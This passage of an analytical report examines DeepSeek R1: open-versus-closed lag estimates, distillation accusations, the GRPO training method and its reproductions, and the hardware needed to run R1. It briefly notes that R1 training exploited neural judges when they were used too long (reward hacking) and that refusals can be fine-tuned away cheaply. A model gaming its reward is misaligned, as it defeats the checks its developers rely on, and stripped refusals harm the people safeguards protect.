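R1 scores higher than both September models in each table. The first closed model to reach R1's score was o1, which gives a lag of 34 days, or 46 if the 5 December version also scored that high.

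The lags from the two indices differ by 96 days, but their estimates of how good R1 was may differ very little. The best closed score rises in steps. It jumped on 12 September, stayed flat for almost three months, and jumped again in December. An open model that scores just below o1-mini gets a lag of 130 days, and one that scores just above it gets 46 or 34. On the October figures R1 was only 1.2 points above o1-mini, so a slightly lower score would have almost quadrupled its lag. The uncertainty is larger than that margin, since Epoch AI's May 2026 table gives o1-mini an interval of 133 to 143 and R1 one of 137 to 145.

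The choice of tests can easily change R1's score by a point or two. R1 was level with o1 in competition mathematics but far behind on obscure facts, so an index that gives more weight to facts will rank it lower. Both indices are reasonable, and reporting both lags is better than averaging them, since the average is 80 days and no closed model came out 80 days before R1.

### How long users of open models waited

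The 34-day figure means that the closed frontier had moved past R1's level 34 days before R1's release. It is not the time DeepSeek took to equal o1, because R1 scored lower than o1.

The 2026 analysis *How far behind are open models?* separates two questions here. One looks back from an open model and asks how old the closed models of the same standard are. The other looks forward from a closed model and asks when an open one will reach its level. The second can't be answered for today's best closed models, but for the models of 2024 the answers are known. On the May 2026 scores they are:

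| Level to reach | First closed model there | First open model there | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135.97 | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| 136.68 | o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| 142.83 | o1, 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 220 days |

So the 130 days that Raschka found also turn up in Epoch AI's data, as the answer to the forward-looking question.

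The 220-day figure is less firm because DeepSeek's 28 May 2025 update of R1 scored only 0.6 points below o1. Counting that as a tie shortens the wait to 162 days.

Epoch AI counts ties, treating an open model as having caught up when the difference in scores is not statistically significant. By that rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126. R1 scored three points below o1, and their intervals overlap considerably. If that difference isn't significant either, R1 caught up with o1 after 34 days. The rule for ties therefore matters as much as the choice of index. It also affects Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026, which is four months with ties allowed and six months without them.

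The forward-looking wait measures how long defenders had between a capability going on sale and its becoming free to download. For o1-preview's level, that was 130 days. The backward-looking lag would matter more to a buyer choosing between open and closed models on 20 January 2025.

### Time before the public release

All of these figures count from when a company put a model on sale, but the company had the model earlier. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI warns that leading laboratories don't always release their best models, so its figures may understate the gap.

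Counting from o3's announcement instead of the day it went on sale adds 117 days to the time an open model took to pass it. OpenAI announced o3 a month before R1 came out but did not sell it until 16 April 2025. The version it sold scores 147.27 in the May 2026 table, 7.4 points above R1. The first open model to pass that score was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026, 286 days after o3 went on sale and 403 days after the announcement. The longer figure is probably too long, since the version OpenAI sold was not identical to the one it had announced.

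DeepSeek also had some form of R1 privately for at least a few weeks before anyone could download it. It used an early member of the R1 family to help train DeepSeek-V3, which it released on 26 December 2024. Comparing the two companies' skill would require knowing when each first had its model privately, and neither has published those dates. The public dates are the right ones for measuring the capability floor, because the floor depends on what people can download.

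### Whether R1's lag was unusual

On Raschka's measure, R1's lag was ordinary:

| Open model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B followed the closed frontier more closely than R1 did. On Epoch AI's October 2025 scores the two were about equal. The first closed model as good as Llama was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 33 days older, and R1's lag was 34 days. (Llama is another case where a small difference decides the answer. The version tuned for conversation scored 1.7 points lower, which matches it to GPT-4o and gives the same 71 days as Raschka's measure.)

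But TIME reported in 2024 that the same Llama model took about 16 months to match GPT-4. Both figures are right. Llama 3.1 405B was as good as a closed model about two months old, and it was also the first open model to match the original GPT-4, which had come out 16 months earlier. By the second measure, R1 took 130 days to match o1-preview, about a quarter as long. R1's lag at release was normal, but open developers had never before matched a leap of that kind so fast.

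People at the time also expected a longer lag. The 2024 Epoch AI report that TIME covered put the best open models about a year behind closed ones. On a different index from Artificial Analysis, yaroslavvb finds the widest gap on record at DeepSeek-V3, which in December 2024 only matched Claude 3 Opus, a closed model 9.8 months older. Open models seemed furthest behind in reasoning. In Epoch AI's tests, o1 led Phi-4, then the best downloadable model tested, by 20 percentage points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and by 29 on hard mathematics problems. Taken as a forecast, the one-year estimate would have put an open equivalent of o1-preview in September 2025.

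Later averages are shorter than a year. Epoch AI's average was 3.5 months for January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and four months for early 2026. These averages aren't directly comparable with R1's 34 days, which was its lag at release. A model's lag is shortest at release and grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 64 days on 4 November 2026 to 93 days on 3 December, although neither Kimi nor the closed model it had matched had changed. R1's lag had grown to 162 days by the time DeepSeek's update replaced it. The 2026 average covers the whole period between releases, so it will usually be longer than the lag on release day.

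#### Longer lags in hacking and on private tests

General indices also don't show how the lag differs between skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open and closed models on hacking exercises. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. On a 32-step attack in a simulated company network, its closest match was a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It had previously measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) finds a similar lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3,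 using Epoch AI's separate hacking index.

If R1's lag in hacking was typical of that period, it was several months longer than its lag in mathematics. That would fit R1's weakness with tools, which nearly all hacking tasks require.

Careful testers also disagree about how far behind GLM-5.2 is. yaroslavvb puts it 3.4 months behind. The US government's CAISI rates it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The range of estimates for R1 is therefore not surprising.

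Open models lag further behind closed ones on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open model to do so. In 2026 the lag was four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. Tuning to the public tests may explain part of the difference. Faulty hosting could also contribute by lowering open models' scores, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host those models.

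On both sets of tests, the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. This supports the view that R1 came unusually close to the frontier. But the analysis had to reject many thresholds because nobody had tested the relevant models, and an AI model made most of those judgements.

A benchmark called WeirdML suggests a longer lag. It asks models to write programs for strange machine-learning problems, which they are unlikely to have practised. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that neither R1 nor its May update caught up with the closed reasoning models on these tasks, and that no open model had done so eleven months after o1-preview. This is one benchmark with only 19 tasks, but they were hard to prepare for, so the result deserves some weight. R1 followed o1 quickly on the kinds of problem that both companies trained for, but more slowly on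 unfamiliar ones.

Measurements since then disagree on the trend. AISI found a narrower gap in hacking in 2026 than in 2025, and yaroslavvb's measure of the general gap has also shrunk since DeepSeek-V3, but Epoch AI's average gap rose slightly. In November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier, closer than R1 had been on the same index. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind. Users with a single consumer graphics card wait even longer, although Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such a card matched frontier performance within a year.

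### Why DeepSeek could follow so quickly

The most valuable thing rivals learned from OpenAI's release was that the approach worked, so they no longer had to wonder whether a large investment in it would pay off. OpenAI also published several complete chains of thought as examples.

DeepSeek was also well prepared. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. It had experienced staff and was already building a strong base model. Ten weeks is very little time to do such a project from scratch, so DeepSeek had probably begun work on reasoning before September.

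OpenAI suggested another explanation. In late January 2025, it told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation from its models and suspected DeepSeek. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models this way. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. OpenAI did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check which models the data came from or whether any of it was used to train R1.

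DeepSeek told the referees of its paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. They say DeepSeek did not deliberately add such material in the last phase of pre-training.

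This admission is less damaging than it sounds because the data for V3-Base stops in July 2024, two months before o1-preview. The answers on those pages therefore came from older models without o1's training in reasoning. Copying o1's reasoning later would also have been difficult, because OpenAI hid the full chains of thought from customers. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate.

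DeepSeek could still have used answers from OpenAI's models when it tuned V3 for conversation, and R1's later training reused some of V3's tuning data. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told *Nature* that it was impossible to be completely sure R1 had used no OpenAI examples, but that other groups' reproductions suggested the method worked well enough without them. The evidence that R1 did not directly copy o1's reasoning seems good, but it remains unclear whether its training data included ordinary answers from older OpenAI models.

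### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI renewed its complaint in February 2026, in a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. It accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American laboratories, and said that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions, including by sending requests through third parties.

Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese company MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share was below 1%, but it would still be a useful amount of training data, equal to nearly a fifth of the 800,000 samples used to train its six distilled models. Anthropic said some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude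 to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is a way to obtain chains of thought from a company that doesn't show them.

These figures concern later models and Claude, so they can't show how DeepSeek trained R1 in 2024. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse and had an interest in tighter rules. But Anthropic's account is specific enough to take seriously, and makes it likely that distillation has helped some Chinese laboratories keep their lag short since R1.

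It is probably not the whole explanation even now. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article on Z.ai's model of that name, says the simplest explanation for the model's results is that Z.ai is very good at this work and has been doing it longer than almost anyone. Z.ai was not among the three companies that Anthropic named in February.

The explanations imply different future lags. If a skilled team needs only a demonstration that something is possible, the lag begins when a closed developer provides one, even if it never sells the model. Blocking suspicious accounts would not delay rivals much. If followers depend on a closed model's outputs, they can't begin until it is on sale, and its owner can lengthen the lag by hiding its reasoning, checking customers more strictly or delaying the release. Open developers would then stay close behind the frontier but find it hard to overtake. Answers already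 leaked onto the web are a third case, because no developer can recall them and anyone who trains on web pages will pick some up.

For R1, the first explanation fits the dates best. DeepSeek had a reasoning model on its website 69 days after o1-preview, and OpenAI's customers could not then see the full reasoning they would have needed to copy. Stricter checks on OpenAI's accounts might have made V3 slightly worse at conversation, but they would probably not have delayed R1 by much.

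## The published training method and the attempts to reproduce it

DeepSeek published R1's training method as well as its weights. The method can raise the capability floor in a way the weights can't, because it works on other models. The weights gave everyone the same text-only model with 671 billion parameters, but anyone with a suitable base model and enough chips can use the method to make their own reasoning model. For example, *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes using it on a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures. The method also becomes more useful as base models improve, while the R1 weights released in January 2025 don't change.

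### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the simplest example of the method because DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning alone, starting from V3-Base. DeepSeek gave the model questions with known answers. It used a short fixed prompt to tell the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, with no advice on how to reason. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, which differed because a language model picks each token partly at random.

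A program then scored every answer on accuracy and format. To score accuracy, it compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and ran code on test cases. The format score depended only on whether the reasoning was between the right markers. The two scores counted equally, and neither depended on whether the reasoning made sense.

DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. It also reported that two approaches had failed at scale: scoring each step of the reasoning separately, and searching through possible steps as the Go program AlphaGo searches through moves. Publishing the failures probably saved other teams some time.

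Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm that turns the scores into changes to the weights. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with the others to the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

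Here r_i is the score of answer i, mean(r) is the average score of the 16 answers, and std(r) is the standard deviation of those scores, which measures how spread out they are. The result, A_i, is the advantage of answer i. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. (If all 16 follow the format, the format score adds the same amount to each and cancels out.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other results give:

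| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect. When all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why DeepSeek needed a base model that was already a decent guesser, as Subbarao Kambhampati, a referee of the *Nature* paper, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will produce at least one right answer in 81% of its groups of 16, compared with 15% for a model that solves it one time in a hundred.

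GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the probability of any token and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps.

Each training step used 32 questions and 512 answers. Over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 and from about 55% to 90% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The answers also became much longer. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both score and length jumped. The word "wait" was almost absent from the model's reasoning early in training but became common after step 8,000, often where the model went back to check its work. DeepSeek called one such passage an "aha moment".

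The 62-point rise on AIME overstates how much mathematics the model learned, because a base model is bad at answering questions of any kind. DeepSeek-V3, the same base model after more conventional tuning, scored 39.2%, so more than a third of the rise might have been possible without R1-Zero's training. But the comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek had used an early relative of R1 to help tune V3.

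### What each stage of R1 added

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and it was poor at everyday requests. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek collected several thousand correct and readable answers from R1-Zero. Human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more conversational style, and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the result.
2. **First reinforcement learning.** This worked much as it had for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for reasoning in a single language.
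3. **Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples.** The model from the second stage wrote about 600,000 samples of reasoning, after DeepSeek had thrown out the wrong answers. The other 200,000 covered such things as writing, translation and factual questions, and partly came from V3's tuning data.
4. **Second reinforcement learning.** Rules still scored the reasoning questions, but neural networks judged the helpfulness and safety of other answers. DeepSeek used these judges only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

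DeepSeek tested the model after each stage:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL | After 800,000 samples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
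| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (everyday requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After the cold start, the model was 25 points better than R1-Zero at following format instructions and 19 points worse on AIME. The first round of reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss on AIME. The 800,000 samples included program repair, which helps explain the 19-point gain in code editing. The last stage barely improved mathematics scores but added more than 25 points on everyday requests.

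R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and nine points lower on the newer CNMO problems. The simple method could therefore produce most of R1's mathematical ability, and the extra stages mainly made the model pleasant and practical to use. This helped anyone hoping to copy R1, because the simple method needs no examples of reasoning.

The third stage also shows how much one model can learn from another through written samples. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base afresh instead of continuing from the model it had just trained with reinforcement learning. The new model could learn from the earlier one only through the text of the samples, yet it scored four points higher on AIME.

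### What DeepSeek left out

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights, code for running the model, and a report that gave the GRPO formula and outlined the training stages. It did not publish the training questions, the 800,000 samples, the training code or most of the settings. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of how R1 reasons, describes the data for R1-Zero only as coming "from unknown sources".

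DeepSeek's later, longer paper fills many of these gaps. It gives learning rates, batch sizes, some of the prompts used to prepare data, and the number of training questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. In the version prepared for journal review, DeepSeek also promises to release the training data, but "xxx" appears where the web address should be. The referees received the data as an attachment.

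The published figures are also not quite consistent. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions. The paper lists 80,000 reasoning questions, or 88,000 if that total excludes the 8,000 bug-fixing problems. Either R1-Zero was trained on a larger set than the paper describes or one of the numbers is wrong, and outsiders can't tell which without the data.

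These omissions made R1 impossible to copy exactly. Other teams could still copy the method by collecting competition problems and writing their own training code, but they had to rediscover the settings by trial and error.

### The main reproductions

Jiayi Pan and colleagues had TinyZero, one of the first attempts to reproduce the method, on GitHub by 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on arithmetic puzzles and put the cost at under $30. This checked that the method worked at all, but it is only weak evidence about harder problems.

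Hugging Face started Open-R1 the same month, describing it as "a fully open reproduction" of R1. Lewis Tunstall, one of the *Nature* referees, worked on it. The project's most useful early product was probably OpenR1-Math-220k, a set of mathematics problems that other projects could use in place of the questions DeepSeek had withheld.

The stronger tests came in March 2025. DeepSeek had also tried its method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller base model than V3-Base, and reported 47.0% on AIME 2024. This gave outsiders a fair target, because they could download the same base model.

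#### DAPO's missing details

Researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University fell well short of the target at first. In *DAPO* (2025), they report that plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B reached only 30%. They then added one change at a time:

| Change to the training | AIME 2024 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
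| Penalize answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, so that long answers count for more | 42 |
| Skip questions where all the answers are right or all are wrong | 50 |

The last change, which brought the largest gain, addresses the problem in the advantage formula. As a model improves, it gets more questions right in all 16 attempts, so it learns from fewer questions in each batch. The DAPO team kept drawing questions until every question in the batch had both right and wrong answers.

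To help unlikely tokens, the DAPO team raised GRPO's upper limit on each update from the usual 0.2 to 0.28. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in a single update, so an unusual but useful line of reasoning spreads slowly. The team suspected that the R1 report had left out critical details, and DeepSeek's longer paper suggests they were right. It gives the limit for R1's first round of reinforcement learning as 10, fifty times the usual setting, and describes the choice as crucial, though the January report had not mentioned it.

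#### Open-Reasoner-Zero and a cheap small model

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached 48.1% from the same base model with a simpler approach. They used PPO instead of GRPO, gave no reward for format, and dropped the penalty for drifting from earlier versions of the model. DeepSeek had found that PPO does badly at a common default setting but nearly matches GRPO when tuned, and Hu and colleagues arrived at the same tuned value. The result therefore doesn't depend on GRPO, although GRPO saves memory and effort.

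Hu and colleagues correctly say that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but their steps were much larger. Each used 8,192 answers, compared with 512 in DeepSeek's run, so their 1,200 steps used about 9.8 million answers, while DeepSeek's 10,000 or so used a little over 5 million. DAPO's claim to have halved the number of steps is a fairer comparison because each of its steps also used 512 answers, although it generated others that it discarded.

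Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) described a much smaller run in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, for 27 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips. Many university groups could afford the total of 216 GPU hours. The model solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, or 43.3%.

| Training run | Base model | Reported effort | AIME 2024 |
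|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base (671 billion parameters) | 10,400 steps, 5.3 million answers | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek's smaller run | Qwen2.5-32B | Over 10,000 steps, more than 5 million answers | 47.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 1,200 steps, 9.8 million answers | 48.1 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | About half of DeepSeek's steps | 50 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 216 GPU hours | 43.3 |

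Within two months, two independent teams had matched DeepSeek's result on the same base model. This is strong evidence that the method works as described and doesn't depend on anything undisclosed in DeepSeek's data. Both teams released their code and data, so later teams had a more complete recipe than DeepSeek had given them.

The evidence from these projects is narrow, despite their number. None of the teams repeated the training on V3-Base, which would have taken far more chips. They concentrated on mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and all started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which turned out to be unusually well suited to this kind of training.

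### Whether the training adds ability or draws it out

Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when they gave it the bare questions, but scored zero when they wrapped the questions in the prompt that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. A team that starts training with the wrong prompt will therefore see a large improvement, but part of it will come from the model recovering an ability that the prompt had suppressed. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba included questions with their answers in the model's pre-training data.

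This is part of a larger dispute about what reinforcement learning does. DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero emphasizes the model's discovery of new reasoning strategies by trial and error. The alternative view is that the base model could already produce the right reasoning, but only rarely, and training made it do so more often.

The second view has some direct evidence from R1's base model. Liu and colleagues ran V3-Base on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a reproduction in which the model learned to correct itself without ever using such phrases. The "aha moment" is therefore poor evidence that a new ability has appeared.

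Longer answers are doubtful evidence too. GRPO as DeepSeek published it divides each answer's effect by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. Liu and colleagues show that this pushes a model towards long wrong answers, and that removing the division prevents much of the growth in length without hurting accuracy.

#### Counting attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the question more systematically in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 2% on that problem, but a pass@256 of 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99%.

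A hypothetical example shows how training can improve one measure and worsen the other. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. Training raises the chance to 60% for the first problem and lowers it to zero for the second. The average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but with 256 attempts per problem, the expected share of problems solved falls from 99% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful, although it can no longer solve the second problem.

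Yue and colleagues found this pattern in almost everything they tested. They compared Qwen and Llama base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, including models from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a project that applied R1-Zero's method to a range of open base models. The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

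An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts may guess it by accident. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing almost never produces code that passes every test. The base models' success over many attempts therefore seems to be mostly real.

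It is less clear that the result applies to R1. V3-Base is more than twenty times larger than the largest model in the study, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for much longer and on more varied problems than in many of the runs the study examined. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would take a model past its base. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can do so with a curriculum, a planned order of training problems. This is plausible because under GRPO a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but it may be able to solve that problem after learning to solve easier ones.

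#### Why the base model matters so much

DeepSeek's early failures are consistent with Yue's results. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which made no real progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. It succeeded only after moving to models with 32 billion parameters or more, and concluded that the method needs a large base model.

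Size can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues later succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model that had been pre-trained on a great deal of mathematics. When they tried a small Llama model, reinforcement learning barely helped until they gave it extra pre-training on mathematics. Reinforcement learning can only improve a model that sometimes succeeds, and both size and relevant pre-training make success more likely.

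DeepSeek tested whether recent base models reason well because their training data included leaked answers from o1. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. After about 10,000 steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own conversational version. This modest gain can't have come from o1.

DeepSeek's conclusions are closer to the second view than its talk of discovery suggests. It writes that pre-trained models "inherently possess substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that V3-Base had been trained on enough mathematics and code to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. R1's training most likely mainly drew out and strengthened what V3-Base could already do, and perhaps added something on the hardest problems. A direct test would give V3-Base and R1-Zero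 several hundred attempts at each of the same problems. R1 solves 90% of AIME 2024 within 64 attempts, so V3-Base would have a high score to beat.

### How much of the rise was already in V3

If this is right, much of R1's ability was already in V3-Base, which anyone could download from 26 December 2024. That doesn't mean the public capability floor was already at R1's level, because a model that finds the right answer once in 200 attempts is useless to someone who can't tell which attempt is right, and for most questions nobody can tell without solving the problem. The exceptions are tasks with an automatic check, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. For those, a V3-Base user could have had some of R1's ability in December by running the model hundreds of times.

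Training is the other way to bring out a latent ability. The capability floor includes what an open model can do after someone has fine-tuned away its refusals, since that takes only a little extra training. It doesn't include what V3-Base could do after reinforcement learning, which takes far more effort. R1-Zero required 512 high-end chips for more than eight days and a method that nobody outside a few companies had made work at that scale. R1's release on 20 January mainly supplied the method to organizations that had the chips, but it gave everyone else the ability itself, so for them the floor rose by the full amount that day.

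The latent-ability view also strengthens the case for treating V3 and R1 as one effort, which puts the rise in the floor at 7.8 ECI points instead of 5.6.

The early reproductions added a tested training recipe, with code and data, that anyone could apply to the next strong base model, but they did not raise the floor themselves. DAPO's 50% on AIME 2024 only matched the older QwQ-32B-Preview and was 30 points below R1. Models of the same size trained on R1's outputs did better.

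The published training method changes how much capability an open release can add. Before 2025, a developer could reasonably judge a base model it published by its performance after ordinary tuning. Now the developer also has to consider how much others could improve the model with reinforcement learning. R1 scored about twice as high on AIME as V3, which shares its base model.

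## Distilled models and models built on R1

Very few people could run R1 on their own computers. DeepSeek's six smaller models brought much of R1's ability in mathematics and programming to ordinary machines. They were made by distillation, which was cheap enough for other developers to use, and within weeks several had published their own models.

### What it takes to run R1

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token, which amounts to 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. The arithmetic per token is therefore about the same as for an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters. The machine still has to hold all 671 billion in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

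The memory a model needs, in bytes, is its number of parameters times the bits stored for each, divided by eight. At eight bits each, R1's parameters slightly exceed the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. DeepSeek's own example runs the model on 16 Nvidia H800 chips across two servers.

Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each parameter with fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy:

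| Model | As released | At 4 bits per parameter | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 GB | 336 GB | A server with eight 80 GB chips |
| Distilled 70B | 140 GB | 35 GB | One data-centre chip or two gaming cards |
| Distilled 32B | 64 GB | 16 GB | One gaming card with 24 GB |
| Distilled 14B | 28 GB | 7 GB | One gaming card with 12 GB |
| Distilled 7B and 8B | 14–16 GB | About 4 GB | A recent laptop |
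| Distilled 1.5B | 3 GB | About 1 GB | A phone |

These figures leave out the working memory a model needs while it writes, which can add several gigabytes when the chain of thought is long.

Within a week of the release, Unsloth, a small company that publishes compressed models, shrank R1 to 131 gigabytes, or about 1.6 bits per parameter. Compressing every layer equally made the model repeat itself endlessly, so Unsloth kept the most sensitive layers at higher precision. It tested the result mainly by asking the model to program a copy of the game Flappy Bird, which is weak evidence of how much reasoning ability survived.

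The compressed version fits in a desktop computer with 192 gigabytes of ordinary memory, but it runs slowly. Each token requires reading the 37 billion active parameters, which take up about 7 gigabytes at this level of compression. Ordinary memory moves perhaps 100 gigabytes a second, so the computer can write at most 14 tokens a second. R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens on competition mathematics problems from 2024, so a problem would take at least ten minutes on average.

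Most people who wanted to use the full model therefore paid a provider to run it. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1, at $15 and $60. A mathematics problem of average length cost about two cents with R1. OpenAI also billed for o1's hidden reasoning, so the same problem would have cost 53 cents if o1 had reasoned at the same length.

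Other hosts charged more than DeepSeek. Together AI and Fireworks, two American companies, at first charged roughly $7 to $8 per million tokens, which was still less than a seventh of o1's output price. Customers who didn't want to send their data to China had a reason to pay more. A hosted copy strictly doesn't count as part of the capability floor, because the host can refuse a customer. But R1's licence allows anyone to host it, so customers turned away by one company can go to another, or rent chips and run the model themselves.

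Smaller models matter most for people who want to run a model on their own hardware. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of downloads. Part of this lead comes from automated software tests that repeatedly download small models, and part from the large number of small models available. Among the ten most popular models at each size, a typical small model had only about four times as many downloads as one above 100 billion parameters (Hugging Face, 2026).

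### How DeepSeek made the six small models

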